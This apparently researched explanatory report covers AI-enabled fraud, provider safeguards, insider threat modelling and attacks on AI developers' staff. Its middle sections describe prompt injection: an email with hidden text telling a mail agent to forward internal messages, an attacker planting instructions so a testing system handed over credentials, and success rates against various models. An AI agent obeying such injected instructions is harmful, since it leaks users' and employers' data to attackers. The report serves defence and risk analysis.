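A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can monitor use for signs of fraud, ban accounts, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

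Refusals work best when the purpose of a request is obvious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was using its Claude models to build a phishing portal and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent with requests that looked harmless on their own.

Safety instructions from the provider can also reduce harmful responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.7 percent of these requests without instructions from the provider, and to 99.5 percent with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website. With those instructions, it refused 0.3 percent of legitimate requests. These rates are averages across subjects such as drugs and violence, so they don't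 show how often the model would help someone impersonate a colleague.

A model can also refuse only part of a request. In one test, a user asked a model to write a deceptive phone call scene for a novel. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would have worked just as well in a real call.

AI providers have to look at a whole operation to detect some kinds of fraud, because no single conversation reveals the deception. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

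Outsiders can help AI providers investigate misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says a lead from WhatsApp prompted its investigation of a Cambodian group that impersonated law enforcement, among other schemes. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. An employer that reports the addresses used against its staff may therefore help a provider find the attacker's account.

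Banned operators often return. Anthropic banned one operator for giving biology researchers covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. A hacktivist worked for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid account, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers.

The number of bans doesn't show how much misuse a provider prevents, because nobody knows how many accounts it missed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Phishing became 8.6 percent less common among them between the first and second halves of the year. Attackers may have moved on to other tasks, used other models for phishing, or become better at hiding it.

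### Whether to watch for impersonated roles

A provider usually can't tell which employee will receive a message, but it can often see who the message is supposed to be from. It could give extra scrutiny to requests to write as IT support or a senior executive, since attackers impersonate both to deceive employees in the roles that can do the most damage. Attackers use other disguises too. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), OpenAI banned accounts that had posed as law firms and US officials.

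The role a user asks an AI model to write as is weak evidence of social engineering by itself, because real IT departments send notices about passwords and assistants write in their bosses' names every day. The request is more suspicious if the message names a real person at an organization with no connection to the user's account and also asks the recipient for a password, a code or money.

AI providers may do better to use a fraud detector's flag to start a closer look at the account than to block the request, because blocking every flagged request could mostly hurt honest users. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 10,000 requests to write as IT support or an executive, and 100 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90 percent of the fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would flag 90 fraudulent requests and 198 legitimate ones. If only 10 were fraudulent,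 it would flag 9 of those and about 200 legitimate requests.

Phishing alone can't identify the most dangerous accounts in that closer look. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used spear phishing about equally often.

Much of the burden of stricter rules would fall on trainers and testers, because a good phishing test looks like a real attack. Anthropic runs a verification program that lets defenders keep using its models for security work that attackers also do. A similar program for phishing tests could require the employer's written approval and proof that it owns the email domain being tested. If that took two hours a year per employer at $50 an hour, it would cost $100 per employer, or $10,000 a year for a training company with 100 clients.

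An AI model should require more than a user's word that a test is authorized. Anthropic found that its September model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. A help-desk employee who believes whatever a caller says has the same weakness.

On balance, knowing which roles are vulnerable gives providers a reason to monitor certain requests more closely and verify testers, but not to refuse every request to write in an executive's name. Companies that sell voice cloning can act more directly by requiring proof that the speaker consents.

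### Models that no provider monitors

None of these measures covers models that people download and run themselves, such as the ones that wrote the personalized emails to German university staff.

A ban also can't undo what someone has already built. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to develop a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the platform used local models, so the ban did not affect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may also divide their work among several AI models. Each provider then sees only part of the activity.

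Safeguards on the strongest AI models still matter for attacks that need those models, but attackers don't need such a model to write a convincing email. An employer therefore shouldn't expect its staff to receive fewer deceptive requests just because AI companies have tightened their rules.

### How hidden instructions deceive an AI agent

An AI agent that handles mail or support requests has to read text from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in that text. In Anthropic's example, an email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for an inbox summary, the agent reads the hidden text and may follow it as if the user had written it.

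Tricking an AI agent this way resembles tricking a payroll clerk with an email that seems to come from a colleague. In both cases, the attacker has no authority to give the instruction but gets it to a person or system that can carry it out. The clerk may notice that the request is odd and phone the colleague, but the agent can do so only if the employer has built such a check into the system.

Copies of an agent also share their weaknesses. If an attacker fools one of 12 help-desk employees, the other 11 might still refuse the same request, but an email that fools one of 12 copies of an agent will probably fool the rest.

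The security company Barracuda has already found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three related methods of stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without the victim clicking on anything.

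In the best-documented criminal case, Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking attacker planted instructions that made an AI vendor's automated testing system hand over the credentials it held, including keys for several companies' AI models. The attacker then used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in four days. The system could not have revealed those keys if it had not had access to them.

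Customer-service chatbots can be useful to attackers even if they hold no secrets. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 for finding flaws in such chatbots. Some could email a transcript of the conversation without properly checking who had asked for it. De Ceukelaire showed that an attacker could use this feature to send phishing emails from the company's own address.

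### How often the attacks succeed

The choice of model greatly affects how often prompt injections succeed. The security company Gray Swan tests models with prompt injections that people wrote for public competitions, and Anthropic reports results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. For most models from other companies, the rate after 15 attempts was between 24 and 53 percent.

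Models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injection attacks succeeded against that older model 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been 99 percent, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others. An employer should therefore test each of an agent's tasks separately.

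The result also depends on the attacker. Anthropic reports further tests of Fable 5.1 in which the attacker could adapt or had prepared attacks against an earlier model.

| Setting | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, original automated attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
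| Using a web browser | 2.6% | 0% |

The extra safeguards are probes that scan whatever the agent reads for injected instructions. In the browser test, a second safeguard checked actions before the agent took them.

Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, so the attacker's 56.9 percent success rate is much higher than an employer should expect from ordinary criminals. But even with the probes, at least one attack succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. No attack succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be almost 3 percent of scenarios.

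Anthropic's safety software passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack occurred when that model followed the hidden instructions. An employer therefore has to test the whole product it will use, because the model named in the contract may not handle every request.

Benchmark scores also go out of date. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases in Gray Swan's test. In September, Anthropic put the rate at 4.8 percent, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

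The 0.1 percent success rate is not directly comparable to the 5 percent assumed for human help-desk agents in the earlier example, because Gray Swan did not test whether a persuasive caller could talk an AI agent into a reset. Attackers can also make repeated attempts on software at little cost. If each email had an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker would need 2,995 emails for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At three cents each, they would cost about $90.

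### Permissions for an agent in an exposed role

An employer should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a deceived agent can do. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Removing either ability reduces the risk. An agent that summarizes mail doesn't need to be able to send it, and one that answers questions from the public doesn't need access to employees' mailboxes.

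| Agent's work | Permissions it should lack | Actions that need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk | Registering devices, changing contact details, resetting powerful accounts | Any reset where the caller lacks the required proof |
| Mail handling | Creating forwarding rules, reading other people's mailboxes | Writing to a new outside address, sending internal files outside |
| Invoices | Editing bank details, releasing payments | Adding a supplier, accepting new bank details after a call-back |
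| Customer chat | Emailing any address a visitor types, reading other customers' records | Large refunds, changes to a customer's contact details |

Heaton advises giving each action its own check. That check should be outside the agent. If a help-desk agent can reset ordinary passwords, separate software should confirm the caller's proof of identity before allowing the reset. An attacker who persuades the agent then still can't get a password reset without that proof.

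The agent should also have its own account, with only the access its work requires. If it uses an employee's login, it gets all of that employee's permissions, and investigators can't tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee acted. Passwords and keys should stay in software that uses them on the agent's behalf, so that the agent can't reveal them.

When an action needs a person's approval, that person should see the actual recipient, attachment or account number. The agent's summary isn't enough, because a hidden instruction may have changed it. The most damaging actions should require approval from two people, not counting the agent.

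Approvals cost little if they are rare. If a mail agent needs approval to write to five new outside addresses a day and each approval takes a minute, approvals take about 21 hours over 250 working days and cost roughly $1,000 a year. If the agent requests approval 200 times a day, people will probably start approving without looking. Removing some of the agent's tasks would then be better than adding more approvals.

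These limits also help when an attacker deceives the employee who instructs the agent. Software that detects hidden instructions would miss this attack because the instruction comes from a legitimate user.

### Using AI to screen messages and calls

AI can also screen messages before they reach people in high-risk roles. The German university's spam filter missed nearly all the test emails, so filtering has much room to improve. A language model could detect, for example, that a supplier who has used the same bank for years is asking for payment to a different one.

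Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That figure doesn't measure how accurately ChatGPT identifies scams. Anthropic's probes blocked more than three-quarters of the otherwise successful attacks in the two coding tests, but they check for instructions aimed at an agent rather than lies aimed at a person. Those results also don't show how often the probes flag harmless text.

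Because fraud is rare, most of the alarms a fraud screen raises can be false. Suppose a payments team receives 50,000 outside emails a year, of which 40 are fraudulent. A screen that catches 90 percent of the fraud and flags 1 percent of genuine mail would raise 36 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. At five minutes per alarm, checking all of them would cost about $2,200 a year.

With the figures from the earlier ranking example, the screen would reduce the payments team's expected loss from $300,000 to about $32,000. Even a screen that caught a quarter of the fraud would save about $70,000. Both results assume that staff keep checking alarms properly when 14 of every 15 are false.

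The screen can be more sensitive for some roles than for others. In that example, the expected loss from a fraudulent request was $8,000 in payments and $400 in sales. If a check costs about $4 and always exposes a fraud, it is worth making when the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 1,900 in payments, or about 1 in 100 in sales.

Software that detects cloned voices is harder to justify at a help desk. If five of 10,000 callers were impostors using cloned voices, a detector that caught four of them and flagged 5 percent of genuine callers would raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. Barrington and colleagues' experiment showed that human listeners are no substitute.

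Such a detector also checks only whether a voice is synthetic, not whether the caller is who they claim to be. It would pass an impostor who speaks in their own voice, and it might flag an employee who uses a speech device because of a disability. An alarm can justify an extra check, but staff should always make the call-back, even when there is no alarm.

A model that screens mail reads text from attackers, so they can try prompt injection against it too. It should be able to flag or hold a message, but not send mail, open other files or exempt a sender from later checks.

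Before buying a screening product, an employer can run it silently on its own mail for a month. The product records what it would have flagged, and the security team checks a sample. Because real attacks are rare, the team should add authorized test emails, including some written by AI, and count how many the product misses. The team should report results separately for each high-risk role, since a product that works well on general office mail may perform badly on invoices.

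## Counting deceived employees in insider threat models

Some deceptive messages will get past any screening. An employee who acts on one harms the employer through legitimate access, and most official definitions count that person as an insider threat, regardless of intent.

An insider threat model sets out who has access, how each person could do harm, what signs would reveal it and who responds. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources, including contractors, vendors and repair workers. Insiders can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

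### Malicious, careless and deceived insiders

CISA divides insider threats into intentional and unintentional, and the unintentional ones into negligence and accidents. Negligent insiders know the rules but ignore them, for instance by letting someone follow them through a secure door. Accidents include sending a document to a mistyped address and clicking on a phishing link.

Those two accidents need different defenses because a typing error is unplanned, while an attacker who has fooled one employee will try the same story on the next. *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* therefore treats manipulation by an outsider as a separate problem. The 2014 paper, by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, comes partly from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. It defines an unintentional insider threat as a current or former employee,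 contractor or business partner with authorized access who, without malicious intent, unwittingly causes harm or substantially raises the chance of serious harm later.

The words about later harm matter for help desks because an agent who tells a caller what a password reset requires does no immediate harm but makes the next call more likely to succeed.

A payroll clerk who sends a colleague's salary to the wrong account could belong to any of the three types.

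| Type | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The clerk controls the new account | A second approver, and a review of the clerk's earlier changes |
| Careless | The clerk skipped the call-back check to clear a queue | Software that blocks the change until the clerk records the call |
| Deceived | The clerk made the call, but an attacker had taken over the colleague's phone number | A second way to confirm the change |

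The types can overlap. A clerk who skips the check and then pays an impostor is both careless and deceived. An employee who knowingly sells a login to criminals is malicious, even if the criminals suggested it.

### Why grievances are a poor guide

CISA attributes intentional insider threats to personal gain or grievance, such as anger over a missed promotion. Looking for resentment or money trouble makes some sense when someone has to decide to do harm, but a deceived employee makes no such decision and usually believes the attacker's request is part of the job.

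Greitzer and colleagues reviewed research that links being deceived to distraction, heavy workloads, time pressure and poor knowledge of the risks. They also cite a study in which people were more likely to fall for social engineering if they were trusting, obeyed authority or had a strong sense of obligation, all traits that a manager might well value in an employee.

Resentment or debt might make people easier to deceive, though Greitzer and colleagues did not test this. Someone in debt might be more tempted by a fake job offer, for example. But even a fairly strong link would be of little use for deciding whom to watch. If 5 percent of staff seemed aggrieved and were twice as likely as everyone else to be deceived, they would make up only about 10 percent of the deceived employees, and an employer that watched only them would miss the other 90 percent.

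The paper's 28 real cases contain few clues about motives, because 25 came from news articles. They do show that awareness doesn't always protect people. One victim knew that phishing emails were reaching his organization, which may have made him more willing to accept an offer of protection that was itself phishing. At a government organization, about five employees fell for an email about benefits even though they had all received training after an earlier attack.

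Greitzer and colleagues also describe how a doubtful request can become convincing. An employee who wants to help looks for signs that the caller is genuine. Each sign strengthens that desire, and the employee pays less attention to contrary evidence. Honesty doesn't protect employees from this process, and helpful employees are more susceptible to it.

### A model that starts from the account

An insider threat model works better if it starts with what each account can do. The employer already knows this if it has made an access list to rank its roles. For each dangerous action, the model should include a malicious account holder, an honest account holder following an outsider's instructions, and an outsider using the account directly.

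Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether an employee was deceived. An employer can stop a harmful action before it knows why the employee took it, but it needs to know why before it decides what to do about the employee.

Long service and a clean record may justify a lower estimate of an employee's malice, but not of their susceptibility to deception. In the invented ranking example, the help desk had a 40 percent chance of a loss from deception in a year. If it has 12 agents, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning malicious that year, the chance that at least one does is about 1.2 percent. Perfect vetting would remove that risk but would not reduce the 40 percent chance of a loss from deception.

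The same approach covers outsourced staff and AI agents, which have permissions but no finances or career disappointments to watch. CISA moved partway in this direction when it revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guide now covers AI-generated phishing and deepfakes that deceive employees. SecureWorld considers that a reasonable starting point, but notes that the guide doesn't cover the risks that AI agents themselves create.

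### An honest administrator's stolen session

Suppose an administrator with ten years' service signs in with a hardware key at nine in the morning. An hour later, a caller posing as IT support persuades her to install a program that steals the cookie keeping her logged in. The attacker, in another country, uses the cookie to create a new administrator account and tries to delete the backups.

| What the security team can see | If the model looks for motives | If the model looks at the account |
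|---|---|---|
| Ten years' service, no complaints or debts | Low risk | No evidence that she can't be deceived |
| A valid login with a hardware key | Normal | Evidence of who signed in at nine, but not of who is acting now |
| One session active in two countries | Perhaps she is traveling | Suspend the session and call her |
| A new administrator account that nobody requested | Part of her job | Disable it until a second administrator confirms it |
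| An attempt to delete backups | Part of her job | Block it until a second administrator agrees |

A colleague then phones her on the number already on file and asks whether she made the changes and whether anyone has contacted her about her computer. If she was deceived, her answers may help the company find other victims. A malicious employee may lie, but the suspension has already stopped her. The company shouldn't restore the session on her word alone, because the attacker may have told her to expect the call.

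### People hired under false identities

Some outsiders get a company account by being hired. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities, and their pay helps fund its weapons programs. The new employee is a malicious insider from the first day, and the recruiter who approved the application is a deceived insider. The recruiter may have no access to sensitive systems, but approving the application gives an outsider a genuine account and a company laptop.

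In American court cases, a helper in the United States receives the laptop, keeps it at home and connects it so that the worker can control it from abroad. Two helpers received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months in April 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, their group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. The companies' legal, repair and other costs came to at least $3 million. Over more than ten weeks in 2024, someone abroad used a defense contractor's laptop to access its files, and the stolen data included export-controlled information.

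Companies that hire fraudulent remote IT workers can spend more on cleanup than on wages. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes the case of Matthew Knoot, who hosted laptops in Nashville for such workers. At least four companies paid the workers he helped more than $250,000, then spent over $500,000 checking and repairing their systems.

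The Justice Department's announcements don't mention AI in the applications or interviews, but the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) reports that applicants used AI and face-swapping software in video interviews. Mascellino's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (2026) describes how the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in interviews. Neither source establishes how many false hires depended on AI.

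An employer that checks only for fake video can therefore miss the fraud. The FBI (2025) suggests asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make AI-generated video malfunction, but a real person standing in for the worker would pass. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities*, issued with other governments in July 2026, warns that stand-ins increasingly attend interviews and even meet employers in person. Hong (2026), in *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지*, a Korean summary of an NBC report, says North Korean teams have recruited at least 14 Iranians as stand-ins since 2024. At least two received job offers from American companies.

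Physical checks can fail for the same reason. The FBI recommends in-person drug tests or fingerprinting. But the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three Americans who lent their identities for job applications that passed video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. These checks can confirm that an applicant exists without showing who will do the work.

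### Which staff could have stopped a false hire

Several people handle a new hire before their account becomes active, and each sees different evidence. The checks below come from FBI advice. The court announcements don't describe what each employer checked, so we can only infer that these checks would have worked.

| Staff | Check | Scheme it might have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Contact former employers and schools directly | The three Americans' scheme, which put false experience on résumés under real names |
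| Interviewers | Keep an image of the applicant and compare it with the person in later meetings | Any scheme with a stand-in at the interview |
| Staff who ship laptops | Use only the address on the identity documents, or demand proof of any other | Knoot's, in which laptops addressed to "Andrew M." went to Knoot's homes |
| Payroll | Look for employees with matching bank details | The scheme at more than 100 companies, in which shell companies' accounts received millions of dollars |
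| Managers of outside contractors | Audit how the staffing company hires | One in which a front company supplied "certified" workers |

Any one of these checks can fail. A forged document can carry the helper's address, and a person who lends an identity can receive the laptop at their real home. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the problem as spanning recruiting, personnel, immigration compliance and contractor oversight. One person should therefore collect the results and decide when to activate the account. The FBI advises withholding access until the background check is complete.

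The checks should cover every remote job. In September 2026, TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reported that North Korean applicants were also seeking work in healthcare, sales and marketing. The checks should also be the same for every applicant. The FBI notes that North Korean workers often claim to have studied outside the United States, but so do many honest immigrants. Treating foreign education as suspicious would be unfair to them and could break discrimination law.

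If a fraudulent applicant is hired, monitoring their account may still reveal the fraud. The FBI recommends looking for unauthorized remote-control software, logins from several countries within a short time, and company code copied to personal accounts. It acknowledges that developers often copy code this way, so an alert should prompt an inquiry rather than be treated as proof of fraud.

### What close monitoring costs

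As with fraud screens, most alarms will be false because real takeovers are rare. Suppose a company has 50 administrators who each work 250 days a year, and ordinary work triggers an alarm on 1 percent of those days. That makes 125 false alarms a year. If attackers take over one account that year and the system detects it, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be correct.

Spending ten minutes checking each alarm would cost about $1,000 a year at $50 an hour. Treating the alarms as evidence of misconduct would be much more harmful. If only 1 false alarm in 25 led to a formal investigation, the company would wrongly investigate about five of its 50 administrators every year. The company should therefore start by asking the holder about the account, and should not accuse anyone based on an alarm alone.

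Privacy and labor law may also limit what an employer can record. Tolsdorf and colleagues note that rules in the European Union often prohibit tracking individuals in phishing tests. The German hospital in their study needed approval from management, the data protection officer and two works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. The councils required results to cover groups of about 100 people or more. A six-agent help desk would be too small to meet that standard, and even a team average would reveal a good deal about each member.

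Employees can also lose their anonymity by accident. One hospital employee reported the fake website to its hosting company, which forwarded the complaint to the researchers with the employee's name and email address.

Security vendors disagree about how closely to monitor employees. In SecureWorld's article, the head of Above Security calls for continuous understanding of employees' behavior, while the head of Hoxhunt criticizes "fear-based monitoring" and prefers coaching. Both have a commercial interest in which approach employers choose. Close surveillance could plausibly make employees trust their employer less, but neither offers a measurement of that effect.

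An employer can reduce these drawbacks by recording dangerous actions instead of everything a person does. Detecting a deleted backup doesn't require reading an administrator's private messages or timing her breaks. The same rule should apply to everyone who can perform the action, and staff should know what the employer records, who can see the records and when the employer deletes them. According to Security Today, CISA recommends a governance group that includes personnel, legal, privacy and security staff. This group could review any case before the employer investigates a named person.

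### Whether blame reduces reporting

A deceived insider, unlike a malicious one, may tell the employer what happened, which can save time. At the Co-op, the attackers began misusing the account about an hour after the reset, so an agent with immediate doubts could have warned the company before the misuse began.

Fear might prevent such a warning. Of the 530 people in Tolsdorf and colleagues' hospital survey, 60 percent felt at least moderately scared after falling for the test, 41 percent ashamed, 36 percent guilty and 25 percent hostile. The page inviting them to take the survey had already promised anonymity and no professional consequences. The researchers found no clear differences between staff groups.

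Only 28.8 percent of the people invited replied, so the true share who were scared could be anywhere from about 17 percent, if none of the people who didn't reply were scared, to almost 90 percent, if all of them were. The survey also covered only negative emotions, so it can't show how many people found the test useful.

It did not measure reporting either. Tolsdorf and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fear or shame can impair security behavior, and NCSC warns that staff who fear punishment hide mistakes. This suggests that blame delays reports, but the hospital's figures don't demonstrate it. Threatening consequences may even reduce clicking. Ho and colleagues described a trial in which emails containing such threats reduced it about as much as training did. But an employer that lowers its click rate by a few points this way could also receive fewer of the reports it needs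 when someone does click.

The safer policy is to discipline only people who knowingly and repeatedly bypass a check, not those who are fooled or report late. An employer that wants better evidence can randomly show people who fail a test one of two pages. One would thank them for any report and explain what to do next, and the other would give the usual notice of failure. Comparing how many people in each group report the next test, and how quickly, would measure the effect that the hospital survey could not.

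## Applying the ranking inside an AI developer

Fraudsters will target an AI developer's help desk, payroll team and sales staff, as they would at any other company. The company also holds technology that a foreign government might spend years trying to get. A thief can copy that technology without removing the original, so the company may never notice the theft.

### What is worth stealing or altering

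The model weights are the most obvious target. Someone who copies them can run the model on private computers and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't monitor how the copy is used or recall it.

Training code and methods may be worth even more than model weights to a rival that has its own computers. Stolen weights go out of date as better models appear, but a stolen method can improve every model the rival trains afterward. Methods are also harder to guard, because someone can learn one by reading a few pages.

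Unreleased models are valuable because no customer can use them yet. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. According to SiliconANGLE, its employees make heavy use of one of them, Model 2, to write software and generate training data. An attacker who took over one of their accounts could use the model until the company noticed, but wouldn't have its weights.

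Customer data includes whatever people and companies type into the models. According to ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic is moving toward keeping this data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks that are visible only across many requests. The longer a developer keeps this data, the more an attacker can steal by deceiving the staff who read it.

Attackers have reason to alter safety systems even though there is little in them to steal. A changed setting could switch off the filters that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, and nobody might notice for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's own setup caused the gap, but a similar change made by an attacker might go unnoticed for as long.

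Developers don't publish lists of who holds which permission. The table therefore relies on what each job normally requires.

| Asset | Who can probably reach it directly | Who could open the way |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Infrastructure engineers who run storage and training computers; some researchers | Help desk, login administrators, cloud suppliers' staff |
| Training code and methods | Researchers, software engineers | Recruiters, contractors, research leaders' assistants |
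| Unreleased models | Employees who use them at work, outside testers | Help desk, staff who approve new users |
| Customer data | Customer support, misuse investigators, database engineers | Help desk, support contractors |
| Safety settings | Engineers who maintain the filters, staff who grant exemptions | Contractors with exempt accounts, colleagues who approve changes |

Recruiters are on the list because an outsider hired under a false identity gets a genuine account. Outside testers often work for small organizations with their own computers and help desks. An attacker might deceive a tester more easily than an employee, and the developer might never hear about it.

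### What one staff account can open

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts without deceiving anyone. Their write-up, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), says they combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with another in its login system. The intrusion shows what an attacker could reach after successfully deceiving an employee, but not how easily OpenAI's staff can be deceived.

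People can connect ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to other services. The researchers used an employee's Codex to submit a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main internal code repository, to prove that they had access. They say the connections could also have given them access to Slack and email. They reached the repository less than 72 hours after the initial discovery, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report.

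An attacker who tricked an employee into giving up the same account would have had the same connections. An access list should therefore include everything an employee's AI tools can reach, which may include several services an engineer connected months ago and forgot about.

Accounts differ on how sensitive the repository was. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites sources who told the Wall Street Journal that it contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, includes OpenAI's statement that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone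 with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

These accounts are compatible. An ordinary engineer's account may reveal valuable methods without giving access to any weights.

The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, because an intruder could spend weeks looking for something useful, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Internal search tools create a similar problem. In October 2026, an OpenAI engineer was arrested over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that he had used a staff AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. The case involves an alleged malicious insider, but an outsider using a deceived employee's account could ask the tool the same questions.

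### Whom attackers have tried to deceive

News reports about attacks on "AI labs" often group several kinds of target together. Only some of the known cases involved attempts to deceive a developer's employees.

| Case | Target | Attempt to deceive a developer's staff? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum breach, 2023 | Staff discussions about technology | Unknown; the method is not public |
| Emails that Proofpoint reported, May 2024 | Fewer than ten people tied to one US AI organization | Probably |
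| SweetSpecter emails, 2024 | OpenAI employees | Yes; OpenAI confirmed it |
| Expert impersonation, 2026 | AI policy experts at think tanks, universities and law firms | No |
| OpenAI account intrusion, July 2026 | Software and login flaws | No |

*SweetSpecter* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the clearest case, in which a suspected China-based group sent spear phishing emails to OpenAI employees while also using OpenAI's models to support its hacking. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that the attackers posed as a ChatGPT user and wrote to staff about customer support. This approach suits attacks on staff who routinely open messages from strangers.

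Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers target OpenAI employees in phishing attack* reports that the group emailed employees at both their work and personal addresses. The attachments contained malware that could have taken screenshots and stolen data. A company's email filters don't protect personal mailboxes, and the company usually shouldn't read them. But it can give employees hardware security keys for their personal accounts and forbid them to open work files on unmanaged computers.

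The May 2024 emails may belong to the same campaign. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) describes a Chinese-speaking group that tried to install malware on the computers of people tied to a "leading" American AI organization, which the security company Proofpoint did not name. Counting both reports as separate attacks could overstate the number of confirmed attempts.

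In the 2023 breach, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their technology. The systems holding the company's code and user data were unaffected, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, Fortune (2024) reports. The intruder may have tricked an employee into revealing a login or exploited a software flaw.

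Hijackers also took over the X accounts of several OpenAI researchers and executives in 2023 and 2024 and used them to promote fake cryptocurrency, according to BeyondMachines. The report doesn't explain how they took over those accounts either. Messages to colleagues from a well-known researcher's stolen account would still be convincing.

The 2026 campaign targeted policy experts instead. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes how the attackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February and emailed a policy analyst at an American think tank. From July, they posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. They invited experts to contribute to policy work, then sent malware or tried to get passwords in later messages.

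Fewer than ten people received these approaches. Proofpoint linked the group to China and concluded that it wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. The attackers used the names of Anthropic's staff only as a disguise, so the campaign does not show that they reached the staff themselves. But AI developers' policy teams correspond with the same experts, and an attacker who took over an expert's mailbox could continue a real conversation with those teams.

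A developer can make its employees less useful to impersonate by publishing a phone number that outsiders can call to check whether a message came from an employee.

### Why susceptibility rates are missing

No public study gives a click or submission rate for AI company employees by role. The companies may well test their own staff, but attackers could use published results to choose which teams to approach. A company preparing to sell shares has another reason to keep a poor result private.

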